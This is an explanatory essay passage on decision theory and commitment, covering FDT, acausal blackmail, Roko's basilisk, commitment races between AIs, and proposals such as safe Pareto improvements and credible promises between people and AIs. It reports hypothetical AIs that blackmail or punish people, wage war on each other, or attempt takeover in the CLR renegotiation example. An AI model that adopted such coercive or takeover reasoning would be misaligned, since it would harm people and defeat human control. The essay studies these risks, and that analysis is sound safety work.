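If Row cannot tell a Column that follows FDT from any other, Row plays D, and Column gets 2 instead of the 2.8 that a visible commitment would have brought. Now suppose Row can read Column's intentions with probability q, and otherwise expects U and plays D. A Column that would answer No-D with No-U gets 3 when Row can read it and 2 when Row cannot, an average of 2 + q. The visible commitment is still better whenever q is below 0.8. Schelling's house buyer would also need his bet under any decision theory, because the seller cannot read his intentions. The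 need to precommit can therefore count against a decision theory only where the other party would predict the agent without a commitment.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think FDT helps people deal with their later selves. In their example, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to an agent but takes a few dozen trips to the gym, and skipping a trip is worth $1,000. A CDT agent always skips, because going today neither ensures nor prevents later trips. An FDT agent treats this week's decision and next week's as the same decision, so she goes.

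The same reasoning would help the man who puts off an unpleasant task because he counts everything in the future at half its value, but only if the task recurs. To him now, doing it today is worth −2 and doing it in any later week is worth +1. If today's choice settles what he does every week, three later weeks are enough to outweigh today's loss. But if the task comes up only once, he has no later decisions to offset the −2, so under FDT he still puts it off and still needs the penalty that Strotz would have recommended.

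### Doing what you would have bound yourself to do

Some philosophers think that when agents do badly because they cannot bind themselves, their decision theory is not at fault. Meacham attributes this view to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who defended standard decision theory in 2004 with a story about Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to her one at a time over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is a loss of 10.

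No single piece affects whether the total is infinite, so under CDT or EDT she accepts every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly all the apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his coauthors concluded that people who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in this situation.

Meacham replies that this amounts to saying Eve would be fine if she were in some other situation. The excuse would be reasonable if every decision theory led unbound agents to disaster, but his cohesive decision theory does not. It begins with strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem the agent might face. The value of a strategy S is

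CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w. Here iu(w) is how much the agent initially valued the world w, and ic(w : S) is how likely he initially thought it was on the supposition that he follows S. There is a causal and an evidential version of the rule, depending on how one understands that supposition. The agent finds a strategy with the highest value and does what it prescribes for the problem in front of him. Where no strategy is the best, as in Eve's case, Meacham lets the agent settle for one that is close enough, so Eve may stop after a hundred pieces.

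One objection to the rule is that people should act on their current beliefs, not their initial ones. Meacham answers that the rule does use new evidence, because a strategy can prescribe different acts depending on what the agent learns. He adds that the objection begs the question if it rests on the assumption that only standard decision theory can define what is reasonable.

The initial beliefs are harder to specify. A person's actual first beliefs seem an arbitrary basis for adult decisions, so Meacham prefers the beliefs the person ought to have had with no evidence at all. Nobody has ever been in that position, so the rule relies on a commitment that no one could have made.

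### The best disposition and the best act

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, disputes their claim that FDT agents do better. He points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that in the transparent problem, anyone gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whether they see the million or an empty box. FDT agents do better only if one also counts which situations they tend to find themselves in. Schwarz thinks this is sensible to consider when deciding what kind of agent to build, but he does not accept that the best rule to build into an agent must pick out the right act once the agent faces the boxes.

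He also doubts that the engineer would always choose FDT. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so under FDT he has children. A CDT agent in his position doesn't have children and has a much better life. Nobody is punishing the man for his decision theory, but Yudkowsky and Soares could still object that his existence depended on his father's behavior. They claim superiority only for "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's own behavior in the problem at hand.

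The same definition is at issue in Schwarz's case Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon favors agents disposed to take both boxes. Schwarz sees no difference in principle between this and the original problem, where the demon favors agents disposed to take one. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar case, in which a mind reader pays people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They set it aside because the payment depends on what people would do in a different problem. Schwarz's comparison is more persuasive to those who think that the original predictor also rewards a disposition because she has to act before the agent does.

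The engineer could also change what the agent wants, for example by making a CDT hitchhiker value honesty enough to pay the driver. That agent will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face them often, because programs are easier to copy than people and often easier to predict.

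### Loyalty to a past self

In a recent post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied tries to keep FDT's advice while giving up the claim that it is rational. He adapts a case from the philosopher Will MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover the room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. Omega has put a bomb in the left-hand box if and only if it predicted that the person, on seeing a bomb there, would take the right-hand one. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion times, but the person sees a bomb in the left-hand box.

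Under FDT the person takes the left-hand box and burns to death. Someone disposed to do this would almost certainly have found the box empty and avoided the cleaning, and beforehand, avoiding the cleaning looks worth a one in a trillion trillion chance of dying. Many people think this advice refutes FDT. Schmied suggests that the person could see the act as irrational and do it anyway, out of loyalty to a past self who made "the great commitment," a single resolution to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. This leads to the same acts as FDT without requiring anyone to believe that a choice can change the past.

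McClennen would call this person a resolute chooser, because he keeps to a plan against his present judgment, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a theory that makes resolve unnecessary. Another objection to the proposal comes from Parfit, who held that a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. Schmied replies that people can shape their later behavior by resolving to, as when they tell themselves to get up early. He considers it an empirical question whether anyone could hold out in front of the bomb. The defaults in John's savings trial give some reason for doubt.

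The commitment may also come too late to affect a prediction. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has yet predicted them in enough detail.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Schmied's post objected that the proposal concedes too much. The commenter wrote that a core goal of this kind of decision theory is an account of rationality on which people should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied replied that the framing was meant to start a conversation with skeptics, and that LessWrong's own view was closer to correct.

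## Acausal blackmail and commitment races

The predictors in Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker reward agents who will do something costly. A predictor can also make threats, and an agent then does best if the predictor expects the agent to refuse to give in.

### Blackmail by prediction

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless he wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that he will pay. He is then notified by letter that it is running.

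A CDT or EDT agent pays, since he would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and runs the program. Either agent would have paid beforehand to bind himself to refuse. An FDT agent refuses without binding himself, for the same reason that he leaves the $1,000 beside a full box. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, he never receives the letter.

Suppose instead that she wrongly expects 0.09% of refusers to pay. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000, because she always blackmails people who will pay. The FDT agent refuses even with the letter in his hand, when he knows that she has made a mistake and that he will lose the full $1,000,000. Above an error rate of 0.1% he pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which he would pay, apparently a slip for 0.11%.)

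Their other blackmail case, XOR Blackmail, involves no threat. A homeowner hears a rumor that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to him if the house has no termites and he will respond by paying her $1,000, or if it has termites and he will not pay. Under EDT he pays, because once he has the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound. Under CDT and FDT he refuses, because paying does nothing about termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, people who would pay lose $100,900 on average and people who would refuse lose $100,000.

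In both cases a letter still connects the two parties. Acausal blackmail needs no contact between them, because it works only through the victim's reasoning about the threatener or the threatener's prediction of the victim. The victim has to believe that the threatener exists or will exist, work out what it wants, and expect it to punish him if he doesn't comply. The threatener has to predict that the victim will reason this way and is likely enough to give in.

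Suppose the threatener gains 10 if the victim complies and loses 1 if it punishes him. If it will always punish a refusal, the threat is worth making when the chance that he complies is above 1/11, or about 9%. It has no reason to threaten a victim who is certain to refuse, because it would just lose 1 by punishing him. But a victim who usually refuses and occasionally gives in may still be worth threatening.

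In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko applied this idea to a future AI. LessWrong's page *Roko's Basilisk* quotes his suggestion that a benevolent AI "may have precommitted to punish" people who knew about existential risks but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who expected this punishment would give more, making such an AI more likely to exist. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko thought the argument showed that nobody should build an AI of this kind.

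Roko was using "precommitted" in the broad sense, for what the AI would turn out to be disposed to do, since an AI cannot take any formal step before it exists. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, commenters mostly rejected his argument because the AI would have no real reason to follow through. By the time it exists, people have already donated or not, and punishing them would use resources without changing that. An updateless AI might still punish people if a policy of doing so had brought in donations. But donors in 2010 could not examine the code of an AI that nobody had built, so their guesses about it would have been much the same whether or not it later punished anyone. The AI would therefore gain nothing from the policy.

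### Who committed first?

Refusing works against a blackmailer who predicts the victim's answer before deciding whether to threaten. But a threatener could also commit to punishing every refusal, whatever it predicts, so each side wants to commit first. If the victim learns of the threatener's commitment before choosing his own policy, giving in looks best. If he has already committed to refusing and the threatener learns of it in time, the threat is pointless.

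Parfit described such a contest in 1984. Two people who can read each other's intentions share a desert island. The first becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, so the second has to work for him. The second escapes by becoming a "threat-ignorer". Parfit remarks that the first had foolishly not threatened to ignore this change. One day the first forgets that the second now ignores threats, and threatens to set off the bomb unless he is given a coconut. The second refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut.

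The game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other, shows what happens when both sides can commit. Each cell gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the first driver visibly throws out his steering wheel, the second has to choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10. He swerves, and the first driver gets 1. Now suppose each must decide whether to throw out his wheel before he can see what the other has done, and a driver who keeps his wheel swerves. If p is the chance that the other driver has committed, committing is worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p and swerving is worth −p. Committing is better whenever p is below 10%, so two drivers who each put the chance at 5% will both commit and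 crash.

If each driver commits 10% of the time and judges the other correctly, neither can gain by changing his behavior. They crash in 1% of games, and each gets −0.1 on average. They would do better if neither could remove his wheel and both swerved.

### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, warned that advanced AIs could end up in the same position if they choose entirely by expected consequences, and so don't care whether their present options result from bullying. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

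In Kokotajlo's sense, an agent can commit first even if it commits later by the clock. Each agent learns about the others while making its own choices, and it yields to the commitments it has learned about so far. An AI built a century after another could still commit first if it settled its policy without considering the older AI and the older AI predicted that policy.

This gives an agent a reason to stop thinking early. More thought would improve its policy, but might also reveal a commitment it would have to yield to. Becoming updateless would protect the agent, because it would then keep to the policy that looked best before it learned of the commitment. Kokotajlo compared becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, all based on what the agent believes at that moment. No real agent will have worked out everything that follows from its beliefs. He had once resolved to be updateless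 himself, and was later glad that he could not bind himself to it.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide early on to punish bullies heavily. The first counts it as bullying to demand more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. The second uses the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of a resource, the second AI has no use for more than 50, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI about 67 units and the second about 33, which is two-thirds of each one's maximum. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. If each insists on its own solution, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war. Kokotajlo did not say that this was the most likely outcome, but he pointed out that an AI could make a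 devastating commitment simply by altering its code.

A commenter replied that a driver in Chicken can wear a blindfold, because the other driver gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel if the first driver can't see him do it. Schelling's bargainer makes himself unreachable by mail for the same reason. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is much like making a commitment, because it binds the driver to act on what he already believes. If both drivers wear blindfolds and each expects the other to swerve, they can still crash.

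### Would capable agents avoid the trap?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He imagines dividing $10 with someone who threatens to leave them both with nothing unless he gets $6. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, so he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then average slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, and making the demand earlier would not help. Yudkowsky would average about $3.33 instead of the $4 he could get by giving in.

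The same approach works in Chicken. A driver whose opponent has thrown out his steering wheel can go straight with a probability just above 1/11. The opponent then averages slightly less than 10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 10 = 0, so he gains nothing by committing. But this deters only opponents who know about the policy before they commit. Against an opponent who has already committed, it lowers the driver's own average payoff from −1 to about −1.8.

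Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these cases well. But he noted that under the standard accounts of rationality, an agent chooses only by expected consequences, and such an agent would take the $4 once the other side had committed. People might build an AI to follow one of these accounts, or an AI might pick one up early on and already be in a commitment race by the time it could change itself.

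Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and doubted that it has a good solution even in theory. He did not see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he did not know how to resolve the underlying problem and said he had only been describing properties that a solution would need.

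Other critics on LessWrong object that Yudkowsky's rule assumes the other player will adjust to it. That player could instead commit to punishing anyone whose idea of a fair share differs from his own, and hope that Yudkowsky adjusts. Equal shares may be an obvious point of agreement when two players are in the same position, but when they are not, as with the 100 units, both can have reasonable standards and still disagree.

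A 2024 critique argues that becoming updateless doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that responds to what it learns about others gives them a way to influence it. If it refuses to respond, it keeps its bargaining power but risks conflict. A completely updateless agent never needs to avoid information, but it has to choose its policy for every situation using beliefs it held before it knew much about the world. If two such agents start out believing that most others will predict them and give in, both will refuse to yield. A 2023 critique argues that skill at other kinds of problems, including cooperation, does not guarantee skill at this one, and that people might build their own bad decisions about commitments into early AIs.

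*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that agents don't need to hurry, because a superintelligent AI can think about its own commitment for as long as it likes, provided that it finishes before simulating the other side. The post also argues that the commitment should punish mildly. Suppose two AIs each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys enough of the other's share to bring it down to 49%, plus another half point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, because 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47.

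Within days the author found a possibly fatal flaw. An AI could add an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to anyone who made an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception cannot have encouraged those demands, and it avoids some crashes. But if AIs add it, agents do best by making extreme demands without thinking ahead, and the race may return. The author still thought the scheme might keep a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and Yudkowsky's rule supports it too. Neither scheme ensures that commitments will be compatible, but under both, a small disagreement does much less harm than a large one.

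### Two proposed remedies

One proposal, a protocol called Boomerang, gives agents time to withdraw their commitments. Agents register their commitments with a trusted system, such as the Ethereum network or an international body, which records the order in which they arrive. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. Of two agents, only the one who registered later may make this decision depend on the other's decision.

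Suppose Alice throws out her steering wheel and Bob, who has not yet seen this, throws out his a second later. Bob can now submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice does not withdraw hers. Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob swerves and gets −1 instead of −10. He could still refuse to back down in the hope of frightening her, but both know that he committed second and has a safe way out.

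According to the proposal, the hardest part would be stopping agents from binding themselves elsewhere. The protocol also needs a shared record of who committed when. AIs that influence each other only through prediction would have no such record, and the order that matters for them is not chronological.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, proposed another approach, safe Pareto improvements, in an April 2026 agenda. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In the agenda's example, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. They could promise to back down if their demands conflict, but each may fear that the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more. With a safe Pareto improvement,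 they make the same demands as before but arrange for a conflict to do less damage.

Chicken shows why the demands have to stay the same. Suppose padding on the cars changes the payoff of a crash from −10 to −3. If each driver still commits 10% of the time, his average payoff rises from −0.1 to −0.03. But committing is now the better choice whenever the chance that the other driver has committed is below one-third. If both drivers adjust by committing one-third of the time, they crash in one game out of nine and average −0.33, which is worse than the −0.1 they averaged without the padding.

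One such improvement is a "surrogate goal", where an AI also comes to care about something harmless and gives in to threats against it exactly as often as it would have given in to the original threats. A threatener then loses nothing by targeting the harmless thing, and does less damage if it carries out the threat. Another improvement is a renegotiation program. In the agenda's example, one AI demands 50% of the say over a successor's values and the other demands 80%, and under their original programs one of them would set off a doomsday device. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but if these conflict, both AIs attempt a takeover without the device.

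The Center expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but worries that they or their developers will rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might reasonably forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. It is also unclear under what conditions each agent would agree to use these methods, since an agent that expects conflict to be less harmful may raise its demands beforehand, as the drivers with padded cars did.

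### Promises between people and AIs

Some AI safety writers now also use "precommitment" for promises that people and AIs might make to each other. The April 2026 essay that started the argument over definitions on LessWrong ends with this use, and its sequel is about how either side could check the other's promises. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes such a deal. An AI that has goals its developers did not intend, but is not powerful enough to take over, promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term. In return, people promise to compensate it later if they can verify that it complied.

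The AI has little reason to believe them. It cannot sue, and *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, points out that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them. Forethought wants companies to be able to make honest offers that a model can recognize as honest. Under Nardo's scheme, the AI would name people it trusts to keep a promise that no court would enforce. The sequel objects that this depends on the honesty of a small group, and favors writing human promises as programs that an AI can inspect.

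Suppose a company tells an AI that its restrictions are temporary. The people who said so may leave, and their successors may feel no obligation to lift the restrictions. A program could specify the exact conditions for ending each restriction, and alert the public if those conditions were met but the restriction stayed in place. The AI could read the program before agreeing to cooperate.

Even then, the AI would have to trust more than the program. The sequel compares the situation to a parent who lets a child buy a video game if it stays in a time-locked safe during exams. The parent can inspect the safe, but the child might play at a friend's house. Similarly, a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people promised or that they will act on the result. In 2016, attackers exploited a bug in an investment fund run by code on Ethereum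 and took about $50 million. Ethereum's users then changed the record to repay the investors, although the code had allowed the withdrawals.

Verifying that an AI will keep its side of a deal is harder still, and the author found little or no research on how to do it. If agents could prove their intentions to each other, they could cooperate even in a single encounter, but their threats would also be more credible. The author therefore wants designers to make cooperative promises easier to verify than threats.
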